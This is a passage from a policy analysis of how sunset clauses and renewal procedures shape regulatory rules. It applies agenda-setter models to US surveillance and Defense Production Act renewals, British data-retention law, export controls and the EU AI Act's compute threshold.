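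Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley examined 544 school districts in New York and found that large districts behaved more like the budget-maximising official in the model, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. All these studies concern residents' votes on budgets, so they support the mechanism but don't show how strong it would be in a legislature.

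In the model, the drafter also knows what legislators will accept. Oregon's officials often guessed wrong, and 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. When they tried again, 16 resubmitted the same figure, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually got a budget approved. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some voters changed their minds as school closures came nearer. The drafter of a renewal bill may get only one attempt before the deadline, so a wrong guess can end the rule.

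Voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. In Oregon, voters behaved almost as if state grants to their schools didn't exist, so a refusal looked worse than it was, and officials benefited from the mistake. Legislators can make the opposite mistake, as the Texas House did in 2019 when it first voted down the plumbing bill, believing that a safety net would save the board.

Whether a sunset narrows or widens a rule depends mostly on whether members can amend the renewal bill. Suppose a rule was meant to have a breadth of 4 but has drifted to 7 as cheaper computing brought more developers under it. If the rule is permanent, a committee that prefers a wide rule can keep it at 7 by never bringing forward a bill. An expiry date forces the committee to propose something. If members can amend the proposal, they will bring it down to 4, and the committee will accept this because it prefers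 4 to no rule. If members can only vote yes or no, a committee that wants 8 gets 8, which is wider than the rule that expired.

Real legislatures also have more than one decisive member. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* lists the president, the sixtieth senator (whose vote can end a filibuster) and the median member of the House majority. Suppose a bill needs the votes of the median legislator, who prefers 4, and a senator who prefers 2. The senator would rather have no rule than anything above 4, so even after a complete lapse, a drafter who wants 8 can get only 4. If the senator prefers 0, no renewal passes at all. Requiring broad agreement therefore protects against widening but makes an accidental lapse more likely.

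A single line also oversimplifies scope, because legislators could reasonably disagree about where on it to place a bill that narrows one part of a rule and widens another.

### The American surveillance renewals

The model fits the surveillance renewals fairly well. Nobody has measured where the median legislator stood, so this is an interpretation rather than a test. In 2015 the reformers had a bill ready when section 215 was about to lapse, and members who had blocked a similar bill the year before gave way. In 2024 the drafters of the Section 702 renewal wanted tighter rules for the FBI but also a broader definition of service provider, and members who feared a lapse accepted both. The drafters did not have complete control, because the House was able to vote on a warrant requirement, and that vote tied.

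When a US surveillance law lapsed in June 2026, legislators disagreed about the reversion point, meaning the situation that follows if a law is not renewed. Supporters of renewal described it as very low. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that officials credited the programme with helping to disrupt terrorist plots and kill the leader of al-Qaida in 2022. In Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Senator Cotton warned that even a lapse of a few weeks could have fatal consequences. Kia Hamadanchy, senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, expected no immediate consequences because the court's certification was still in force. Senator Grassley hoped that was right but said it was "not a certainty".

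Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, took a middle position. He told KIOS that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", although he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. In the model's terms, enough members believed a lapse would feel much like the existing law, so the drafters had little to threaten them with.

### Britain's 2014 and 2016 Acts

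Britain gives a fuller example of a temporary power that a broader law replaced. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said. British retention rules depended on the directive, and ministers worried that companies would begin deleting the records. In July Parliament hurried through the *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*.

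Section 1 of the 2014 Act let a minister order any "public telecommunications operator" to retain such records if the minister considered the order necessary and proportionate for at least one of eight listed purposes, such as national security or preventing crime. Other sections dealt with interception warrants and companies based abroad. Section 8 set all the main provisions to expire on 31 December 2016. The Act also provided for a review of investigatory powers, so that Parliament would have better information when choosing a replacement.

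In 2014 the Conservatives governed in coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who had earlier blocked a Conservative plan to make companies log the websites people visited. The Conservatives won a majority in 2015, before the deadline, so the Home Office could write the replacement without Liberal Democrat consent.

The government also faced a legal challenge from two members of Parliament, Tom Watson and David Davis, according to *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*, a wiki page by the campaign group Open Rights Group. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that sections 1 and 2 of the Act were incompatible with European privacy protections. The ruling would have put pressure on ministers to rewrite the retention power even if it had had no expiry date.

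The replacement was the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It let ministers send retention orders to any telecommunications operator, including those running private networks. The orders could now require companies to keep "internet connection records", which show the websites and online services that a device connects to. The Act also covered hacking by the police and intelligence agencies and the collection of data in bulk, most of which would have continued even if the 2014 Act had lapsed. The new Act had no expiry date. It only required the minister to report, after about five years, on how it was working.

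There is still a good case for the 2016 Act. Agencies had already been hacking and collecting data in bulk under older, vaguer laws, so part of the apparent widening was Parliament openly authorising existing practice. The Act required an independent judicial commissioner to approve retention orders as well as the most intrusive warrants, which a minister had to sign first. It replaced several overlapping watchdogs with one Investigatory Powers Commissioner and made it a crime for officials to deliberately obtain communications records unlawfully. Parliamentary committees spent months on the draft, and the Labour opposition won further protections before supporting it. Supporters of sunset clauses hope for this kind of debate, which Parliament had allowed very little time for in 2014.

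The government removed the retention sections of the 2014 Act on 30 December 2016, a day before they would have expired, and brought the new retention power into force at the same time. It left out one safeguard, the paragraph requiring a judicial commissioner's approval, which took effect only later.

Compared with the 2014 Act, the new law covered more companies, required more of them and lasted indefinitely, but it put the state's use of the information under closer supervision. The deadline gave members a reason not to reject the bill, and the Home Office, which wanted wider powers, drafted it. However, the government had a majority and could probably have passed a similar bill without a deadline. The case is therefore better evidence that an expiry date can fail to narrow a power than that it widens one. The legislators who accepted the 2014 Act because it was temporary could not choose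 who would draft its replacement.

### Must-pass bills, short extensions and crises

Legislators have much more to lose by voting no when the renewal is part of a must-pass bill. Suppose the drafters put the renewal into the annual defence bill, and losing that bill would be as bad for the median legislator as a rule three points from the one she wants. If the rule would otherwise lapse completely, she loses seven points when the bill fails, four from the lapse and three from the defence bill, so she will vote for a rule anywhere on the line. With the savings clause she loses four points, one from the rule and three from the defence bill, so bills from 0 to 8 pass again and the clause no longer moderates the outcome.

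A must-pass bill can make even a permanent rule less secure by creating the pressure of a deadline. If the rule stands at 4 and someone attaches a change to the defence bill, the median legislator will accept anything from 1 to 7. An expiry date adds a reason to use a must-pass bill, because the renewal has to pass by a certain day and the defence or funding bill may be the only large bill still moving through the legislature.

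Drafters of must-pass bills often do less than this arithmetic would allow. Negotiators care mostly about defence or funding and don't want a fight over something else to sink the bill. This may be why Congress changed only the expiry date when it put surveillance renewals into defence bills in 2009 and 2023. For a compute rule with a fixed threshold, though, a renewal that changes only the date leaves in place all the drift since the last vote.

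Short extensions usually weaken the drafter. Suppose the expiring rule stands at 5 and members can always extend it for a few weeks. Rejecting a bad bill then leaves them at 5 instead of 0, so only bills from 3 to 5 can pass. A drafter who wants 8 therefore has good reason to resist an extension until the last moment. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), a theoretical paper, reports a related result, that an agenda setter loses much of her power when she and the voters can keep reconsidering a policy indefinitely, because she cannot commit to stopping. But extensions also postpone the review, and a series of them can in effect renew the rule without anyone examining it.

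A crisis near the deadline changes what legislators want as well as how they see a lapse. If an attack moves the median legislator's preferred rule from 4 to 6, the widest bill she will accept rises from 8 to the top of the line after a complete lapse, and from 5 to 9 with the savings clause. Each point she moves up lets a drafter widen the bill by two points, until it reaches the top of the line. If news of abuses instead moves her preferred rule from 4 to 2, the widest bill she will accept falls to 4 after a complete lapse and to 3 with the savings clause. A legislature that sets an expiry date years ahead can't know whether an attack or a scandal will come near the deadline.

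Opponents can also exploit a crisis. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds two features to Romer and Rosenthal's model. Policies fit the world less well over time, and voters blame the party in power when nobody repairs them. The opposition can then gain by blocking a repair, so the majority often has to offer concessions to pass one. In the model, the majority gains when the problem is large but has to concede when it is small. One of the paper's examples is Theresa May's attempt to pass a Brexit deal before a fixed deadline. The prospect of leaving the European Union without a deal was supposed to make members of Parliament accept her terms, but opponents in her own party blocked them and she lost her job.

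Whether the drafter keeps the advantage that Romer and Rosenthal describe depends on whether voters blame whoever blocks a renewal. That is hard to predict for a compute rule, because few voters would notice a lapse unless something went wrong soon afterwards.

### Who would write the renewal of a compute rule

In a parliamentary system, the ministry that runs the hypothetical reporting statute would probably draft its renewal. Its officials would want to keep receiving reports and to close any gaps they had found, which might mean asking broader questions or gaining the power to lower the threshold. Some of these changes could be sensible. Police and intelligence agencies could also ask for access to the reports before anyone outside government had seen the bill.

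In the United States, committee leaders and their staff would write the bill, probably with technical help from the agency, and the largest developers would propose their own wording. Those developers would want fewer questions and less frequent reports. They might also ask for the federal rule to override state laws, but probably not for a higher threshold that would exempt their smaller competitors. If the renewal became part of a defence bill, the negotiators would mainly want a short, uncontroversial text.

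Universities, small developers and cloud customers have the strongest interest in limiting coverage or access, but they are the least likely to draft the renewal bill, so they would depend on amendments. A legislature with its own expert staff could do some of the drafting for them. Baugus and Bose describe state sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that lets legislatures limit the executive's influence over boards and agencies. The setter model supports this as long as the legislature writes the bill itself instead of receiving one from the agency.

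The drafters' power would also depend on what else was in the statute. If it contained only a reporting duty, most legislators might see a lapse as only mildly harmful and refuse to go much beyond the rule they wanted. If the statute also overrode state AI laws, a lapse could bring dozens of state rules back into force. The largest developers would then fear a lapse as much as the agency did, and both might accept a much wider federal rule to avoid it.

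## Have compute rules already rested on powers that expire?

Several American compute measures have depended on older powers that expire or are closely related to one that expired. But Congress has never voted on whether to renew a compute rule.

| Older power | Who renews it | Connection to compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Congress, by passing a law | Reports from AI developers under Executive Order 14110 |
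| National emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015 | The president, by a yearly notice | Proposed customer checks by cloud providers |
| Export Administration Act of 1979 | Congress, until a permanent law replaced it in 2018 | Forerunner of the law behind today's chip controls |

### The reporting duty

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 so that President Truman could direct industry during the Korean War. Under the Act, the president can require companies to put government orders first and can pay them to expand production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Act also lets the president obtain from "any person" the information he judges necessary to administer or enforce it.

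Executive Order 14110 used this information power to create a compute rule. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Before the department proposed in September 2024 to require quarterly reports by regulation, it had collected the first answers from major developers and cloud companies through a mandatory survey, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The proposal would have made this collection routine by amending an existing regulation on surveys of the defence industry. The bureau justified the reports in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), as a way to assess "defense-relevant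 capabilities".

Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), another law firm's summary, says the proposed rule would have covered clusters whose machines were networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that minimum would complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days. The executive order had set a provisional networking figure of 100 gigabits per second, so the department narrowed this trigger within a year, without a vote or a deadline.

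President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the regulation was still a proposal. The information power behind the regulation was next due to expire on 30 September 2025, so the reporting duty ended eight months before Congress had to decide whether to renew that power. The revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could order the same survey again while the Act remained in force.

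### Seventy-six years of renewals

Most of the Act expires, including the information power. The four permanent sections restrict wage and price controls, protect companies from lawsuits for obeying the government's orders, allow certain agreements between companies, and let the government review foreign investments.

Congress has renewed the expiring parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

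The 1953 renewal did narrow the Act considerably. Congress kept three of its seven titles and let the other four expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government lost its powers under the Act to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress could keep some powers and drop others because the Act had separate titles. The Korean War was also ending, and President Eisenhower had begun lifting wage and price controls that February, so the executive was not fighting to keep all of these powers.

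Since then, Congress has expanded the Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness, in 1994, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, in 2003. This broad definition lets presidents find new uses for the Act between renewals. They have invoked it for missiles, baby formula, pandemic supplies and clean energy. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its shares under the Act, which does not explicitly authorise buying shares. In October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

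In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a general-purpose tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties. Cato generally opposes such intervention, but the spending figures also support his description. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027 alone, more than twice the $13.1 billion or more that Congress had provided since fiscal 2020.

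The AI reporting duty was another of these new uses. If it had survived until the 2025 deadline, members of Congress would have decided on missile production, minerals and AI reports in a single vote. Few would have rejected the whole Act because of a questionnaire sent to at most 15 companies. An expiry date on such a general power puts much less pressure on a compute rule than an expiry date on the rule itself.

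The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During the second lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over other customers' orders. But they could arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The savings clause protects contracts and similar commitments, so it is unclear whether Commerce could have used it to finish a survey of AI developers.

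The Defense Production Act's earlier lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War. In January 1991, days before the bombing of Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742. It let departments demand priority deliveries for the armed forces under other statutes, including the Selective Service Act, so the government still had a legal basis for such demands.

### The renewal now before Congress

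Since the Act lapsed in 2025, Congress has extended it for short periods, first to 30 January 2026 and then, through the annual defence bill, to 30 September. President Trump signed a government funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes this law extended. The Senate's August text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), put the new expiry date at 11 December 2026.

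Another extension of the Act looks likely, and either a funding bill or the defence bill could include it. In late November the White House sent Congress a list of adjustments for a funding bill that could run through 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee preferred that it end in February. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

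In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a fuller revision, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the expiring parts until 30 September 2031. Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would add a DPA Modernization Act to the annual defence bill. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would change only the expiry date, to 2031.

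H.R. 7688 would narrow some parts of the Act and widen others. The president could demand priority for government orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The government could not use the Act to acquire shares if that would bring its stake in a company to 15 percent or more. However, "national defense" would include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies, and the fund that pays for projects could carry $2 billion from one year to the next instead of $750 million. The bill would remove the president's power to waive certain checks on subsidies, but it would also remove one of those checks, the requirement that Congress pass a law to approve larger projects.

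The information power would remain broad. The new emergency condition would apply only to priority orders, so a president could still survey AI developers without declaring an emergency. The bill would bar the president from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, and would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000. Even the higher fine is small compared with the cost of a 10^26-operation training run, which was about $70 million at 2024 prices.

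### Emergencies that continue by notice

The proposal for cloud providers relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president control many transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad.

President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. In January 2021, President Trump relied on that emergency to order the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report large training runs, and the department included both requirements in the rule it proposed in January 2024.

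The 1977 Act's focus on foreign interests limited this proposal more than any expiration date did. Commerce could not easily use the Act to question an American developer about an ordinary domestic training run. The proposal would still have affected American customers, because providers would have had to question every customer to learn which ones were foreign.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency also expires on its anniversary unless, during the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. This differs greatly from a sunset clause, because the president both uses the power and can renew it alone.

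The 1976 Act also contains a review clause. Every six months, each house of Congress must meet to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency. Originally the two houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use such legislative vetoes. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

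Neither house of Congress voted on ending a national emergency until 2019, when both voted to end the one President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but President Biden signed that one. An emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979.

Obama, Trump and Biden each continued the cyber emergency by notice. The 1976 Act called for about twenty congressional reviews in the emergency's first ten years, but neither house voted on ending it. Foreign cyberattacks had not stopped, so members might well have voted to continue the emergency. But even a serious debate about it might not have examined what cloud companies would have to report.

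The department had not issued a final cloud rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 but kept his own 2021 order on customer identity. The department could still have used the 2021 order to require identity checks, but not training reports. The chip rule of November 2026 has since brought some remote access to computing under export controls, which no longer need a declared emergency.

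### Export controls without a statute

For most of their recent history, US export controls did need periodic renewal. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licences for exports of civilian goods and technology that could also have military uses. Congress gave the Act an expiry date and repeatedly failed to renew it in time. After shorter lapses in the 1980s and early 1990s, it lapsed from August 1994 to November 2000 and again from August 2001 to August 2018, so it was in force for about nine months of those twenty-four years.

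Exporters needed licences throughout. President Clinton's Executive Order 12924 (1994) and President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13222 (2001) each declared a national emergency and used the 1977 emergency law to keep the regulations in force. Both orders cited the Act's expiration as part of the emergency. After that, an annual notice was enough to continue the controls.

A federal appeals court had accepted a similar arrangement earlier, in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982). It upheld convictions for selling laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during a lapse in an earlier export statute. The president had kept the statute's controls in force under an older emergency law.

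The lapses did make the controls harder to enforce, though exporters needed licences for the same goods as before. For years, penalties under the emergency law were lower than those under the export statute. The Commerce Department's enforcement agents also lost their statutory police powers and had to work as deputies of the US Marshals Service.

This helps explain why Congress could leave the statute expired for seventeen years. Members disagreed over how to balance trade against security, and neither side lost much by letting the deadline pass. The reversion point, Romer and Rosenthal's term for the policy that applies if no bill passes, was close to the existing rules, so nobody could use the threat of a lapse to force a bill through.

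Congress replaced most of the 1979 Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, part of that year's defence bill. The bill set a new expiry date for the Defense Production Act but made the export control law permanent. It also widened the export control system by requiring the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need controls.

Today's controls on advanced chips rest mainly on the 2018 Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security can tighten them without waiting for Congress to renew its authority, as it did with remote access in November 2026. It can also withdraw them, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule and its 10^26 threshold. Restoring an expiry date to the export statute might give Congress more influence over these decisions, but the long lapses suggest that a president could keep the controls without a renewal.

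### Revocation and substitution

The reporting duty ended because a new president revoked it while the statute behind it was still in force. Export controls outlasted their statute because successive presidents kept them in force under another power. The expiry date did not determine whether companies had to comply in either case. These cases only partly test a sunset clause, since Congress never wrote a compute rule with its own expiry date. Several bills now before Congress would write into statute duties on frontier developers that a president could not revoke by executive order.

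If such a statute expired under a sunset clause, the government could still impose similar requirements under other powers. Suppose the invented reporting duty were an American law and lapsed on 31 December 2031. If the Defense Production Act were in force, the president could send the same developers much the same questions the next day. The president might also question foreign customers of cloud companies under an emergency order. Neither power specifies a compute threshold, so the president could set it at 10^26 FLOP or lower.

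## How can the EU AI Act's compute threshold be reviewed or changed?

The European Union put its compute threshold in a statute, the AI Act of 2024, so no single official can revoke it as President Trump revoked the American reporting duty. The threshold has no expiry date, but the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the figure. The Act also schedules evaluations of the law and lets companies argue for exemptions. If nobody uses these provisions, the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

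The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and banned some uses of AI, but it did not change Articles 51, 52 or 112. It rewrote parts of Article 97 to cover some new powers but kept the existing terms for the compute threshold.

| Provision | Who acts, and when | Evidence | What can change | If nobody acts |
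|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | The Commission, "when necessary" | Technical developments, such as better algorithms or hardware | The threshold, up or down | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
| Article 52 | A model's provider, when it notifies the Commission | The model's own characteristics | Whether that model is covered | The model stays covered |
| Article 97 | Parliament or Council, by about 1 May 2029 | A Commission report due by about 1 November 2028 | Whether the Commission keeps its power over the threshold | The power continues for five more years |
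| Article 112 | The Commission, by August 2028 and August 2029 | Its own evaluations | Any part of the Act, but only through a new law | The Act continues unchanged |

### Changing the figure

Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this figure by a delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, it "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary and has no deadline for making one, although "shall" suggests a duty.

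The article does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which arguably point in opposite directions. However, the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states that updates are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold should usually rise as the most advanced models improve. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *AI Act* leaves some room for a lower figure, since it states that thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk.

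After the Commission adopts a change to the threshold and notifies Parliament and the Council, they have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The change can take effect once that period ends without an objection, or sooner if both say they will not object. This is slow compared with the review every couple of months that Heim and Koessler recommended, but much faster than passing a new law.

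Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's new figure but not amend it. This puts the Commission in a similar position to the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The current threshold is the reversion point, meaning that it stays in force if the proposal fails, so the Commission cannot threaten a lapse. Suppose the decisive member of Parliament prefers a threshold of about 3 × 10^25, halfway between the current 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. She would accept 10^26, which is no further from her preference than 10^25, but would object to 10^27. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, so absent members in effect help the Commission.

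### A power that renews itself

Article 97 looks more like a sunset clause because it gives the Commission its power over the threshold for five years, starting on 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends. The power then continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time.

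This reverses the burden of a sunset clause, because opponents of the power must win a vote to end it. The deadline for opposing the first extension also falls shortly before the 2029 European elections, when Parliament will have little time for careful debate.

A successful vote against the extension would end the Commission's power to amend the threshold, but the threshold itself would stay at 10^25, or at whatever figure the Commission had set by then. Changing it would require a new law, which the Commission would have to propose and both Parliament and the Council would have to approve. For developers who think the threshold is too low, this would probably be worse than leaving the power in place.

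### Exempting or adding a single model

Under Article 52, a provider seeking an exemption must argue, when it notifies the Commission of its model, that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to a law firm's account, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must base its case on the model's capabilities. An argument that the company is small, or that compliance is expensive, would presumably fail.

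The provider bears the burden of proof, and the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays covered.

Under Article 52, the European Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An annex lists criteria including the model's size, training data, number of users and capabilities. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated.

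The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 does not give the same right to providers whose models are covered only because of their compute. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 might have good evidence two years later that the model is far behind the frontier. But under Article 52, the developer is supposed to have made its case at notification, when the model was new and closer to the frontier.

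### The scheduled evaluations

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on certain parts of the Act, including the system of supervision, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must repeat both reports every four years. The report on the whole Act must include a proposal for amendments "where appropriate".

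None of these duties specifically requires the Commission to examine the compute threshold, though the 2029 report could cover it. That report may also arrive about three months too late to help anyone oppose extending the Commission's power. Parliament and the Council would then have to rely mainly on the Commission's separate report about its own use of the power. The invented statute has the same problem with relying on the ministry's own records.

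The Omnibus gives an early example of how a review can widen the Act, in this case for good reasons. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council cited the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review, then explained why they were adding AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Which compute counts

The Commission can also affect which models are covered without changing the 10^25 figure, by specifying which compute counts. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and synthetic data, the model is covered because the Act counts the cumulative total, 1.1 × 10^25. It would not be covered if only pre-training counted.

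*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed study of this question for the Commission. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published it as the work of outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The study recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, unless clear criteria exclude a particular activity. It also recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on the hardware they used and one based on the model's design, so that officials can compare them.

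Erben and colleagues do not expect any definition to last long. They warn that each one gives developers a reason to design models that meet its wording but avoid its purpose. A growing share of capability also comes from computing done after training, when a model works through a problem before answering, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing. Frequent updates make it harder to tell whether a developer has made a new model or changed an old one.

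The July 2025 guidelines did not change the 10^25 threshold but introduced a much lower one. A model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been. Providers of models that exceed only the lower threshold have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

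Guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out for companies how the Commission intends to apply the law. Because they are not a delegated act, Parliament and the Council had no three-month period to block the 10^23 figure. The controls in Article 97 therefore apply to the threshold for systemic risk but not to the one that determines which developers the general-purpose rules cover.

### Why the threshold is still 10^25

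The Commission has been under pressure to change the threshold since at least August 2025, when MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, presumably a fuller one than Article 52 provides. The Commission planned to brief national governments on the threshold that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, because it could change the threshold by itself.

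This helps explain why the Omnibus left the threshold unchanged. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

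The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new compute threshold by late 2026. A misplaced threshold has become more expensive for the companies it covers, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Governments, outside experts and a study for the Commission's science service all called for an update, but the existing rule stayed in place. The duties have applied only since August 2025, though, so the Commission has little experience to review. It may also want to know how many models it can properly assess before deciding how many to cover.

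A sunset clause would have forced a decision by a fixed date. If the 10^25 presumption had been due to expire in August 2026, the Commission would have had to propose a renewal, and Parliament and the Council could have amended the figure. But if they had failed to agree, providers of models covered only because of their compute could have stopped evaluating those models and reporting serious incidents involving them.

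### Raising, keeping or replacing it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models for regulators' limited staff to assess thoroughly, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A model may also become less risky as people learn to defend against its misuse.

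A single increase would soon be out of date. The study reports that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and a threshold of 10^26 would by then be as far behind the frontier as 10^25 is today. The study therefore suggests reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how efficient algorithms have become. It also suggests a threshold defined relative to the frontier.

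Better algorithms are the main reason to keep the present threshold. If efficiency doubles every nine months, it has grown sixteenfold since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be roughly as capable as one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, which would have been an exceptionally large run. If a model that capable was worth supervising in 2023, it may still be worth supervising now that it costs far less to train. A stable threshold also lets companies plan, and providers of harmless models can apply for exemptions.

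Which argument is better depends on what the threshold is for. The EU should raise the figure regularly if it wants to watch whichever models are most advanced, but keep or even lower it if it wants to watch every model above a fixed level of capability. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first aim better, so the case for raising the figure seems stronger under the present text. However, the relationship between capability and risk is still poorly understood, and the study leaves the choice of aim to policymakers.

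The Act may regulate models above the compute threshold partly because regulators are uncertain about them. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators do not know about these models. The Commission has similarly explained that it does not yet understand the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough. If the rule is meant to address that uncertainty, a model that researchers have studied for two years without finding serious dangers should be able to leave the regime, whatever its training compute. A higher threshold would release such models only as a group, and Article 52 is poorly designed for releasing them one by one.

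Other critics would move away from compute. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, point to new model designs that need far fewer operations, and to distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. They worry that a developer might stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation and release a more error-prone model. They accept that companies need a clear rule, but mention other measures, such as benchmark results, revenue or number of users. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) raises similar doubts about compute and discusses qualitative criteria, though it also describes the Commission as short of resources. Judging each model separately would need more staff than counting operations does, and benchmark results could not give the Commission as early a warning as operation counts.

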